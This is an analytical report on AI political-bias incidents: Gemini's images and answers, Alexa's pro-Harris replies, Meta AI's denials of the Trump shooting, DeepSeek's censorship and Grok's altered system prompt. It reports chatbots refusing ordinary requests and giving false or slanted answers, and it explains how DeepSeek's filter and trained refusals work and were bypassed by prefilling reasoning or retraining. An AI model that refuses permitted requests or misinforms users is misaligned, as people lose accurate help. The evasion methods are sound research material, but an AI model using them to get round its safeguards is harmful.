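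A former employee gave almost the opposite account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, saying that executives, alarmed by ChatGPT, had stopped caring about fairness and bias so that they could launch sooner. The source said reviewers had called the chatbot unsafe, but a director had edited their responses and sent the product up to leadership anyway. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches products. The account seems to be mostly about Bard's original release in 2023, so it is weak evidence about the image feature.

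The two accounts disagree about whether Google cared too much or too little about diversity, but in both, managers overrode warnings. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Platformer a less dramatic explanation. He thought the problem was solvable with a lot of work, and that the people at Google "probably weren't given resources" to solve it correctly "in the time available".

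Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He called this completely unacceptable in the memo, which Albergotti published in full. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. Most of these measures address poor testing. Pichai also reported "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts" only five days after the pause. If he was right, Google was probably changing instructions, filters or the small rewriting model, since retraining a large model usually takes longer.

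Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, was more candid at an event in San Francisco in early March. He said Google had "definitely messed up on the image generation", mostly because its testing wasn't thorough, according to Gizmodo. He also said Google hadn't fully understood why Gemini's written answers leaned left in many cases. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quote him as saying "that's not our intention". Brin added that any text model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would produce some answers that felt far left if people tested it deeply enough.

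So Brin could explain the images but not the text, which fits the other evidence. Prompt rewriting for images can't have changed Gemini's answers about ethics or politicians, which need a separate explanation.

### Misgendering and nuclear war

While the image feature was off, people started posting Gemini's written answers. One user asked whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered no. Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* quotes more of the answer, which then greatly weakened the "no" by calling the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer".

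Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, replied that AI mirrors the mistakes of its creators, according to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). But Grok gave nearly the same answer as Gemini. The Daily Dot (2024) reports that when Robert Graham, a technology expert, asked Grok the same question, it answered that one should not misgender Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason". Other people got longer answers from Grok with the same conclusion.

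Musk had promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so xAI probably did not want this answer. Google's and xAI's models had probably learned from similar text, and perhaps from similar ratings of what counts as offensive. A year earlier, ChatGPT had given the same kind of answer to the version of the puzzle that involves a racial slur. When chatbots from three rival companies give the same answer, it is fairly good evidence that they share a rigidity about offensive speech, but much weaker evidence about Google in particular.

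### Narendra Modi and the Indian government

The other famous answer was about Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, which was a few months from a general election. An X user asked Gemini whether Modi, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Donald Trump were fascists. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* reports all three answers. Gemini said that people had accused Modi of policies that some experts would term fascist, and listed reasons including his party's Hindu nationalism and "its use of violence against religious minorities". It called the question about Zelenskyy "complex and highly contested". When asked about Trump, it said that elections involve fast-changing information and suggested Google Search.

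This is better evidence than a single answer because the user compared three. Gemini's answer attributed the word "fascist" to experts but stated the reasons for it as facts, and it did nothing similar for the other two. The Trump reply doesn't address the question. It reads like a stock message that a filter inserts when a request seems to be about an election. If so, the comparison partly shows which politicians the filter covered. Chance may also explain some of the difference, as the technology policy expert Pranesh Prakash pointed out, and nobody seems to have repeated the three questions enough to rule it out.

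On 23 February, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for information technology, said that Gemini's answer about Modi directly violated the country's rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of the criminal code, PTI's *Netizens allege bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) reports. The rule in question bars intermediaries from hosting or publishing obscene or illegal information, among other things. It isn't clear that the rule covers a chatbot, because the 2021 rules don't explicitly include AI models in their definition of an intermediary or a publisher, as the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) points out.

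Chandrasekhar said that Google had apologised to the government and admitted that Gemini was unreliable, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query*. Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* quotes the minister as saying that calling a platform unreliable was "certainly not an excuse to escape from prosecution".

On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models in India, to label them as fallible, and to ensure that the models didn't permit bias or threaten the electoral process. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done. After technologists objected, Chandrasekhar said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and that startups wouldn't need permission, but the Internet Governance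 Project noted that its text made no such distinction.

Such advisories are not binding under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. The government later withdrew this one, which Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, considers a sign of agility. Still, within eight days of the minister's first complaint about one chatbot answer, the government had asked companies to seek permission before launching a class of products.

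### Did the pictures reveal Google's values?

The critics' better argument is that Google put a great deal of work into stopping its image generator from drawing too many white people, but either didn't anticipate the opposite mistake or didn't act on it, although anyone could have found it by asking for a picture of a pope. Few critics think that anyone at Google wanted to see Black Nazis. Quillette argues that nobody pointed out the problem earlier because Google's culture discouraged employees from making politically incorrect observations.

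Former employees who spoke to Block and Reingold support this, saying that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. About 88 percent of political donations by Google employees in 2020 went to Democrats. Such a workforce might easily miss an error that offends mostly conservatives, or notice it and say nothing. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, also called culture Google's biggest obstacle, citing text answers such as a refusal to promote meat.

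Critics have also looked for intent in Google's documents. From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* argues that Google's technical paper on Gemini 1.5 describes the methods, datasets and goals behind the model's political leaning. The technical paper is the right kind of evidence, and it supports the claim that Google deliberately tuned its models on social questions, which Google doesn't deny. But the newsletter, not Google, calls the goal "far-left".

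There are good replies to parts of this case. Shaun Maguire, Block and Reingold's best-known witness, left Google's investment arm in 2019 and so had no direct knowledge of how Google built Gemini. Google Ventures called Maguire's claims about its hiring baseless. Meta and Adobe made the same errors without having the same reputation for activism, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to show a worldwide audience a range of people. The pictures of soldiers can't have served any progressive aim. Solana reports that they upset people on the Gemini team, who considered them offensive to people of colour.

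The comparison with Meta and Adobe counts against the idea that Google was unusual, but a critic can answer that much of the technology industry shared the same priorities in 2024. One Adobe customer blamed "the woke religion" for Firefly's pictures. The comparison can't show whether the three companies' common fault came from a technical shortcut or a shared outlook, and it was probably some of both.

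Gemini's refusals of plain requests for a white person are the hardest part for Google to explain, because a rule meant to produce variety shouldn't cause them. A commenter on the blog post *The Gemini Incident Continues* made the related complaint that the diversity system seemed to work in only one direction, and doubted that it would ever add white people to a picture without any. One innocent possibility is that Gemini learned to avoid phrases such as "white people" because they are common in racist writing, much as ChatGPT may have learned to avoid Trump's name. But testing requests for each race side by side would have quickly revealed the difference, and Google apparently either didn't run that test or didn't act on the result.

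Google did want pictures of people to be diverse by default, as its critics say, and Raghavan and Krawczyk both said so openly. It probably also cared less about errors at the expense of white people, judging by what it failed to catch. The evidence doesn't support the stronger accusation that Google wanted to rewrite history. The preamble and the records of testing before launch would be much better evidence than the pictures. If the preamble included an instruction for the rewriting model to leave historical subjects alone, the Viking pictures were a technical failure. If testers reported such pictures and managers launched anyway, as Solana's sources suggest, Google knew about the problem and decided that fixing it could wait.

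## Alexa and Meta AI during the 2024 US election

On 3 September 2024, two months before the presidential election, a right-wing account on X posted a video of a woman questioning Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When she asked why she should vote for Donald Trump, Alexa replied that it couldn't promote a party or candidate. When she asked the same about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and gave reasons to support her. The video drew millions of views. Trump's spokesman Steven Cheung called it election interference, and Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon in similar terms.

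Amazon said that this was "an error that was quickly fixed" and that Alexa has no political opinions. Neither statement explains the cause, but two later reports do. One draws on documents Amazon employees wrote while still looking for the fault. No comparable documents about Gemini's pictures have become public.

### The missing rule for Harris

The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) describes those documents. Employees first manually blocked Alexa from answering questions about why to support one candidate over another. They took longer to trace the answers to Info LLM, a component Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. The name apparently refers to a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. Alexa had at first made fewer errors on political questions with Info LLM.

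The Post's article doesn't explain why Info LLM answered the question about Harris but not the one about Trump. A month later, Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gave an explanation from an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to House Judiciary Committee staff. According to this source, an information team at Amazon writes "manual overrides", set responses to particular requests. The team had written overrides for Trump and Joe Biden, but none for Harris, who entered the race when Biden withdrew on 21 July.

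Together, the two reports suggest that Alexa worked roughly like this:

1. A user asks why they should vote for a candidate.
2. Alexa checks the request against the overrides.
3. If one matches, as it should for Trump or Biden, Alexa gives the refusal.
4. If none matches, Info LLM composes an answer. The user has asked for reasons to vote for someone, so the answer consists of reasons to vote for them.

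Biden's withdrawal created the gap, and Alexa's language model, Info LLM, exposed it. Without the model, Alexa would probably have read out a search result or failed to answer, and nobody would have filmed either response.

Fox Business' source also explained why Amazon hadn't noticed. Between 21 July and 2 September, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times, or about five times a day. So Alexa gave its reasons to vote for Harris at most 225 times before the video, which millions of people then watched. But a low number of requests is a poor excuse for leaving out a major party's candidate. Cheung said Amazon wouldn't have caught the error if nobody had pointed it out on social media. He was probably right, at least about those six weeks.

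Info LLM's role is well documented, and so is the blocking of answers by hand by Amazon employees. The claim that Trump and Biden had a rule and Harris didn't is less certain, because it is Amazon's own account, relayed by one anonymous person. Still, a false account would have been risky, because Amazon gave it to a committee whose chairman, Jim Jordan, had accused the company of possible censorship and had already subpoenaed it over its treatment of political figures.

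### Refusals in several wordings

The refusals reported in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*, published on the day of the video, fit the account less well. Reporters asked about Trump three times, and Alexa worded its refusal differently each time. One refusal added that providing information about US government policies is the government's own responsibility, which is an odd thing for an Amazon employee to write. Varied wording was a reason to doubt that anyone had written ChatGPT's refusals by hand in 2023, and the same reasoning should apply to Alexa.

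Amazon may have written several versions of the refusal. After the fix, the Post got two quite different refusals to questions about the candidates, one of which began "Well, quite frankly". Or an override may have instructed a language model to refuse without specifying the wording. A third possibility, worse for Amazon, is that Info LLM refused some of the Trump questions without any rule, as ChatGPT apparently did with the Trump poem. In that case the missing override would be only part of the explanation, and the model would have treated the two candidates differently.

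The overrides also didn't catch everything. An Amazon employee flagged a post, with nearly 3 million views, in which Alexa gave "several reasons" not to vote for Trump. AllSides (2024) confirmed that Alexa treated Trump and Harris differently but found that the difference wasn't always reproducible. It also noted examples of Alexa giving reasons to support Trump and refusing to do so for either candidate. One would expect this inconsistency if a small change in wording could get a question past an override.

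### How to tell a gap from a tilt

For about two hours after the video appeared, anyone with an Echo speaker could have asked Alexa other questions to test whether Amazon had forgotten a rule or had set Alexa up to favour Democrats. Either would explain the video, but Alexa's answers to the other questions would differ depending on which was true.

| Question before the fix | If only the Harris rule was missing | If Amazon had tilted Alexa towards Democrats |
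|---|---|---|
| Why should I vote for Joe Biden? | Refusal | Reasons |
| Why should I vote for JD Vance, Trump's running mate? | Reasons | Refusal |
| Why should I not vote for Kamala Harris? | Reasons | Refusal |

The second row assumes Fox Business' source was right that Amazon had written overrides only for presidential candidates. The Biden question is the best of the three because he was a Democrat who supposedly had an override. The same source said Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for Biden, but nobody outside Amazon seems to have tested this before the fix. Jordan asked Amazon which other politicians Alexa had refused to support, according to Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship*, but by then Alexa's answers had changed.

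The answer recurred in the tests that people ran. Fox reporters got it on the Echo Dot and the Echo Pop, but the Echo Show supported neither candidate. When asked about Trump, it gave the date of the 2020 election, and when asked about Harris, it replied that it didn't know who would win in Alaska. This difference between devices suggests that the behaviour depended on the configuration. It is the closest thing to a test of that, because outsiders couldn't change Alexa's instructions.

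Alexa's other political errors don't all favor one side. In October 2023 it told users that the 2020 election had been "stolen", repeating Trump's false claim. The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* attributes this error to a bad source. In September 2024 Alexa listed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate after he had dropped out. Amazon's documents don't attribute that error to Info LLM.

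Amazon's repair worked. On 6 September the fact-checking service VERIFY asked Alexa about both candidates on several devices and got the same refusal, word for word. But the repair shows little about the model. It added an override that stops Info LLM from answering about Harris, so it can't show whether Info LLM would have praised Trump as warmly if Amazon had removed his override instead.

The result was much more likely an oversight than intentional. The documents show engineers searching for a cause, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had planned the result. A few colleagues could in principle have acted without their knowledge, but there is no evidence of that.

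### Meta AI and the attempt on Trump's life

Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, had caused a similar outcry that July. After a gunman shot at Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July, three accounts on X posted the same screenshot, in which Meta AI wrote that it had searched for news of Trump and found nothing about an assassination attempt "today". One of them accused it of "shamelessly censoring" the attack. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) reports that the three posts had more than 175,000 views, but together they are evidence of only one answer.

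More screenshots spread on 28 July. Cercone and Swann (2024), writing for PolitiFact, describe one in which Meta AI declined to discuss the attempt to assassinate Trump, saying it didn't always have up-to-date information. It then gave a detailed answer about Harris's campaign, which had begun eight days after the shooting. Another user asked why it had so much information about Harris and none about the attempt. Meta AI replied that the attempt was "a fictional event", whereas the campaign was real.

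Gizmodo reports that when the New York Post asked Meta AI, "Was the Trump assassination fictional?", the chatbot answered that there had been "no real assassination attempt". The wording of the question only partly excuses this answer. The question was leading, and it described an assassination that never happened, since Trump survived, but Meta AI denied that there had even been an attempt.

Meta's vice president of global policy, Joel Kaplan, explained the assistant's responses on 30 July in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024). He said that chatbots are unreliable on events that happen after their training, and that early reports of the shooting included confusion and conspiracy theories, such as claims that it hadn't happened. Meta therefore programmed the assistant to give a generic response instead of answering questions about the shooting. Kaplan conceded that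 Meta should have updated that response sooner. He added that in "a small number of cases" Meta AI had still given wrong answers, sometimes denying that the shooting had happened. He called this hallucination, the usual term for a model presenting false information as fact.

The training data description that Meta released with Llama 3, the model family behind the assistant, supports the first part of this. It dates from April, before the shooting, and says the data ended in March 2023 for the smaller version and December 2023 for the larger one. Neither version could have learned about the shooting from its training, and a model with no training data about an event may well deny that it happened.

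But Harris's campaign was also too recent for either version's training data. Old training data therefore can't explain why the two answers differed, which is what made the screenshots look partisan. Meta AI must have got its information about Harris from a newer source, presumably the web. Meta's *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024) had advertised access to "real-time information from across the web" three months before the shooting.

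The rule explains the contrast much better. It probably worked like this:

1. A user asks about Harris's campaign. No rule applies, so Meta AI searches the web and summarises what it finds.
2. A user asks about the shooting. The rule applies, and Meta AI gives the generic response.
3. A user asks about the shooting in a way that the rule doesn't catch. If Meta AI doesn't search, or the search finds nothing, the model has only its old training data and may deny the event.

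The third step is partly a guess, since Kaplan didn't say why the rule failed to prevent the wrong answers. It would explain the "fictional event" answer, because the user had asked why the coverage differed, and a model with no information about the shooting could easily have made up a reason.

### What the retests showed

On 29 and 30 July, three PolitiFact staff members gave Meta AI the requests shown in the screenshots. All three got a summary of what was known about the shooting, but one was also told that Harris had not announced a run for president that year. These results are good evidence for Meta's account, because they suggest that Meta AI could discuss the shooting once Meta had changed the rule, and that out-of-date information could also lead it to deny a Democrat's campaign. The tests can't show how common the false denials had been, and Meta is the only source for its claim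 that there were "a small number".

That month, Google's search box also failed to suggest the assassination attempt on Trump to people who began typing about it. Google blamed outdated protections against suggestions related to political violence. A separate bug affected suggestions for both parties, offering "President Barbie" to people who typed "President Ba". By early August, five secretaries of state had complained that Grok was making false claims about whether Harris was eligible for the presidency. Chatbots and search tools were generally handling election news badly, but people on each side mostly noticed the errors that hurt their own side.

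Many people didn't accept Meta's explanation. On the day Kaplan published it, Trump told his supporters to "go after Meta and Google", and a House committee opened an inquiry in August. Meta had just added to the suspicion by putting a fact-check label on the real photograph of Trump raising his fist, which its software had confused with a doctored copy. Experts who spoke to PolitiFact doubted that either company was favouring a candidate on purpose. One of them, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that doing so could provoke a political backlash and damage their businesses. Gizmodo explained the incidents by saying that AI is "a terrible product that doesn't work well".

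Futurism reported that Meta silenced the assistant only after heavy criticism, which differs from Kaplan's order of events. The criticism of late July can't have prompted the change, because some of the screenshots from that time already showed the assistant refusing to answer. Criticism of the earlier screenshot, in which Meta AI claimed to have searched and found nothing, could have prompted it. Kaplan didn't say when Meta introduced the rule, so it isn't clear whether the company acted out of caution or to stop embarrassing answers.

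Kaplan admitted that Meta had chosen not to let Meta AI discuss the shooting, so the company's intent is clearer than Amazon's in that respect. Only its motive is in doubt, and there is little evidence of that beyond Meta's own explanation. Meta gave the committee the same explanation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Oversight Committee investigating Google and Facebook for possible ‘censorship’*.

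People could have checked some of this at the time. Llama 3 was free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware could have run it without Meta's rules or web search and asked about the shooting and Harris's campaign. According to Meta's account, it should have had no information about either. To test Meta's motive, they could have asked Meta AI about other confused, fast-moving news, such as Biden's withdrawal from the race. If it had refused those questions too, that would have supported Kaplan's claim of general caution. If it had answered them, the rule would have looked more selective, although Meta could still have argued that a shooting attracts more dangerous rumours than a withdrawal does.

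That argument is reasonable for the first few days, but Meta AI was still refusing to discuss the shooting on 28 July, when the basic facts had been settled for two weeks. Kaplan's admission that Meta was slow suggests neglect, which is plausible, but only the company's internal messages could show whether anyone there had noticed and decided to leave the rule in place.

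## DeepSeek's refusals about Tiananmen, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's App Store. Users immediately began asking it about subjects the Chinese government censors. A post that spread from Reddit to X on 26 January showed the question "What famous picture has a man with grocery bags in front of tanks?" DeepSeek named the photograph, Tank Man, and dated it to June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. When the answer reached the word "Tiananmen", an apology replaced it. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) confirmed that the app did this.

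Similar reports followed. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) describes DeepSeek refusing questions, keeping to the Communist Party's line, erasing its own replies, and answering differently in different languages. But a writer for the Internet Governance Project (2025) got R1 to call Xi Jinping, China's leader, a dictator and to describe concentration camps in Xinjiang, without any advanced trick.

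Many people concluded, largely correctly, that the Chinese state's censorship was built into the app. The evidence for this is much better than for the earlier incidents, mainly because researchers could run the model outside DeepSeek's own service.

### The filter on DeepSeek's website

An answer that disappears after it is written suggests that one program writes answers and another deletes them. In Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, a tester saw a complete answer replaced by a message that the request was "beyond my current scope". When the tester repeated the request in a new chat, the answer stayed.

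Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, worked out how this happens by decrypting the traffic between the website and the browser. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to DeepSeek and four other Chinese services, in English and in two forms of written Chinese, five times each. The DeepSeek model they tested was V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released a month before R1. The site could block an exchange at three points:

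1. The user sends a question. If the filter objects to it, the server returns an error marked "content filter" and the model writes nothing.
2. If DeepSeek searches the web first, the filter can stop the exchange once the search results arrive.
3. Otherwise the answer reaches the browser piece by piece. If the filter objects partway through, the page deletes the text and displays an apology.

DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 80 questions in English (35 percent) and 30 in each form of Chinese (38 percent) at least once. Blocks at the first point were consistent across all five attempts. In Chinese, the questions blocked there included "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and one about "May 35th", a code for 4 June. Blocks at the third point were less consistent because they depended on what the model happened to write. For example, "Who is the leader of China?" is a harmless question, but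 the answer contains Xi's name.

This probably explains the Tank Man post. The question mentioned neither Tiananmen nor 1989, so it would have passed the first check, but the answer mentioned both. It also explains how Ars Technica could get a full answer on a second try even though the filter was working as DeepSeek intended.

The filter also blocks questions that aren't about politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models failed on the same five questions about the finances of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company. The company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi, and DeepSeek's programming interface returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Three different models are unlikely to refuse the same five questions independently, so the refusals almost certainly came from their shared filter.

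### Running R1 without the filter

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers the network learned in training, so people could run the model without the company's servers, as they could with Meta's Llama 3. Any censorship that remains when someone else hosts the model must come from the model itself or from the new host's configuration.

In January, Fortune (2025) ran a DeepSeek model on a MacBook. R1 is too large for a laptop, so this was a much smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the suppression of the Uyghurs. It wouldn't discuss whether Xi had done anything bad, but it readily discussed the same question about Donald Trump. Because Fortune didn't test R1 itself, these answers don't show that most of R1's censorship was on DeepSeek's servers.

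The full model behaved very differently. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 96 sensitive topics, mostly from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and had another model write 30 questions about each. They then asked the downloaded R1 all 2,880 questions. It censored every answer on 66 topics and more than 90 percent of answers on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored topics, it censored two thirds of its answers.

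R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it censored, it usually skipped the reasoning and either refused or, far more often, recited a paragraph of official positions. A question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, produced a statement that Taiwan has always been part of China. The app's filter wasn't present, so it can't be responsible for these paragraphs.

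These rates apply to topics chosen for being sensitive. Some early figures had a worse problem because they also counted refusals of requests that most chatbots would decline, whatever country the chatbot came from. Webster, in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, put 1,360 prompts to R1 through an outside host and found that it gave stock refusals to about 85 percent, but many of the prompts asked for help with something risky or illegal. When Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, it refused about 83 percent. For their own larger collection, they removed every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored. That left 10,030 prompts, which they then tried in other languages and on other models.

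| Model tested on the 10,030 prompts | Share censored |
|---|---|
| R1, in English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, in Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1, in Korean | 81.34% |
| R1, in Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3, run on Microsoft's servers | 13.40% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The first row doesn't measure how often R1 censors, since the researchers kept only prompts that it had censored. This selection also exaggerates the gap between R1 and the other models. The last row explains Fortune's result, and the row for V3 suggests that DeepSeek used different methods for different models. V3 censored fairly little by itself, so the website's filter must have done much of the censoring, whereas most of R1's censorship was in the model. R1 also summarised and translated censored articles without any sign of censorship, so its trained behaviour seems to depend on direct questions.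 That may be why testers who worded their requests differently got such different impressions.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models and measured how far each model's answers departed from the rest. DeepSeek's R1 stood out in all ten categories, but the copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American topics. Amazon may have changed the model, or its software may have made R1 start reasoning before it answered, which usually prevents the censorship. Either way, testers can't assume a model behaves the same on every host.

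### CAISI's evaluation and DeepSeek's 2026 models

A model can refuse a question, or it can answer at length and mislead. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* measured both with 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, the highest rate among the models compared. The researchers used a programming interface. If it was DeepSeek's own, the company's filter may account for some of the refusals.

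The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones specifically for propaganda. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were lower than that ratio may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

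CAISI later used a larger set of questions, whose scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls R1-0528, an updated R1, the most censored Chinese model the center had tested. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points. This is far below the censorship rates in *R1dacted*, but CAISI measured something narrower and probably didn't count flat refusals as agreement. CAISI also had an interest in the outcome. Its September announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But academic researchers without that interest found the same tendency, so the finding is hard to dismiss.

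DeepSeek's V4 models, from 2026, still treat criticism of China differently. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how readily 19 models comply with requests involving different kinds of political claims. V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests but only 18 percent of those critical of China, the largest drop of any model. V4 Pro's rate fell by 55 percentage points, while more than half of the models dropped by less than 10. The benchmark can't fully separate the model's refusals from the provider's filter. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capabilities such as mathematics and software engineering, so it doesn't help here.

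The cleanest comparison comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used paired requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. As a group, the Chinese models, including one from DeepSeek, were much more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same request set in a foreign democracy or an invented place. General caution can't explain this difference, because a cautious model would also refuse the request when it was set in Atlanta.

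The same study found weaker evidence that Chinese models are stricter than American ones about politics in particular, rather than about harmful requests in general. With only four models from each country, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

### Removing the censorship by retraining

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer the questions it had avoided. The company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and released the retrained model as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues tested it with their 10,030 prompts and found none of the censorship they were looking for.

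They also tried a method that didn't change the weights. When they started R1's reasoning with the words it typically begins with, R1 answered 97.86 percent of the prompts. So R1 already had the information, and training had taught it to withhold it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* provides similar evidence. Censored Chinese models answered more truthfully after being trained on general examples of honesty, not on the censored facts.

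Training a model to censor also takes little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and to some on other sensitive topics, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. DeepSeek could have produced R1's refusals by adding a similarly small number of examples to post-training. This doesn't prove that it did, but R1's stock paragraphs look more like the result of such tuning than like opinions absorbed from the Chinese web.

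Retraining didn't make R1 reliable. Two OpenAI models judged answers to a sample of 600 questions, and they more often rated the original R1's answers, when it was made to reason, factually better than those of the retrained version, R1-1776. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989. A slant may also outlast the refusals, which may be easier to find and train away. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing.

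### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, well before DeepSeek released R1. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the main provisions. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, checks how models answer political questions and can fine companies or shut them down.

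The rules also require companies to prevent illegal content by screening for it and retraining their models. DeepSeek's products have both a filter on the service and refusals trained into the model.

This is strong evidence of intent, because DeepSeek had a legal duty to restrict these subjects and its products restricted them in the ways the rules describe. The study's conclusion is more cautious, since comparing existing models can't prove that regulation caused the difference. ChatGLM, a Chinese model from before the rules took effect, refused only 10 percent of the questions in Chinese, which supports regulation as the cause, though the model's academic origins might also explain the low rate. Refusals alone wouldn't have shown a legal duty. Fortune (2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board in which American models also sometimes applied authoritarian countries' speech restrictions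 to users elsewhere.

But we can't tell from the law what DeepSeek's engineers believe. A company whose staff wanted open discussion of 1989 would face the same rules, and could comply or stay out of the Chinese market. Webster suspects that DeepSeek did the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities, because its refusals were crude and easy to get around. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which allowed others to remove the refusals. This could mean that the company complied reluctantly, or that it cared mostly about mathematics and code and gave politics little thought.

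Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This is another reason to doubt that the refusals simply reflect loyalty to the government, since a loyal developer would have little reason to refuse help with a pro-government petition. Chinese censorship has long targeted collective action more than criticism, and the refusals seem to reflect the same priorities, which needn't match the models' scores on left-right tests.

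Taken alone, the Tank Man post was no better evidence than the screenshot of ChatGPT declining to praise Trump. It became informative because other people could get refusals on demand about Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xi and dozens of related subjects. The censorship continued when researchers ran R1 outside DeepSeek's servers, except in the copy on Amazon, and that exception is unexplained. The likely cause of the censorship was a law that was public before R1 existed.

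## Grok's altered instructions, February and May 2025

In February and May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok changed its political answers because someone had added text to its system prompt. Many users saw the results because Grok replies publicly to people who tag it on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns along with xAI. The cause was different for DeepSeek's R1, which kept censoring when researchers ran it on other computers, because the behaviour was in the model.

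### The instruction to ignore sources

Within days of Grok 3's release in mid-February 2025, users posted screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI quickly added a prompt to stop Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. Grok had also been calling Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation.

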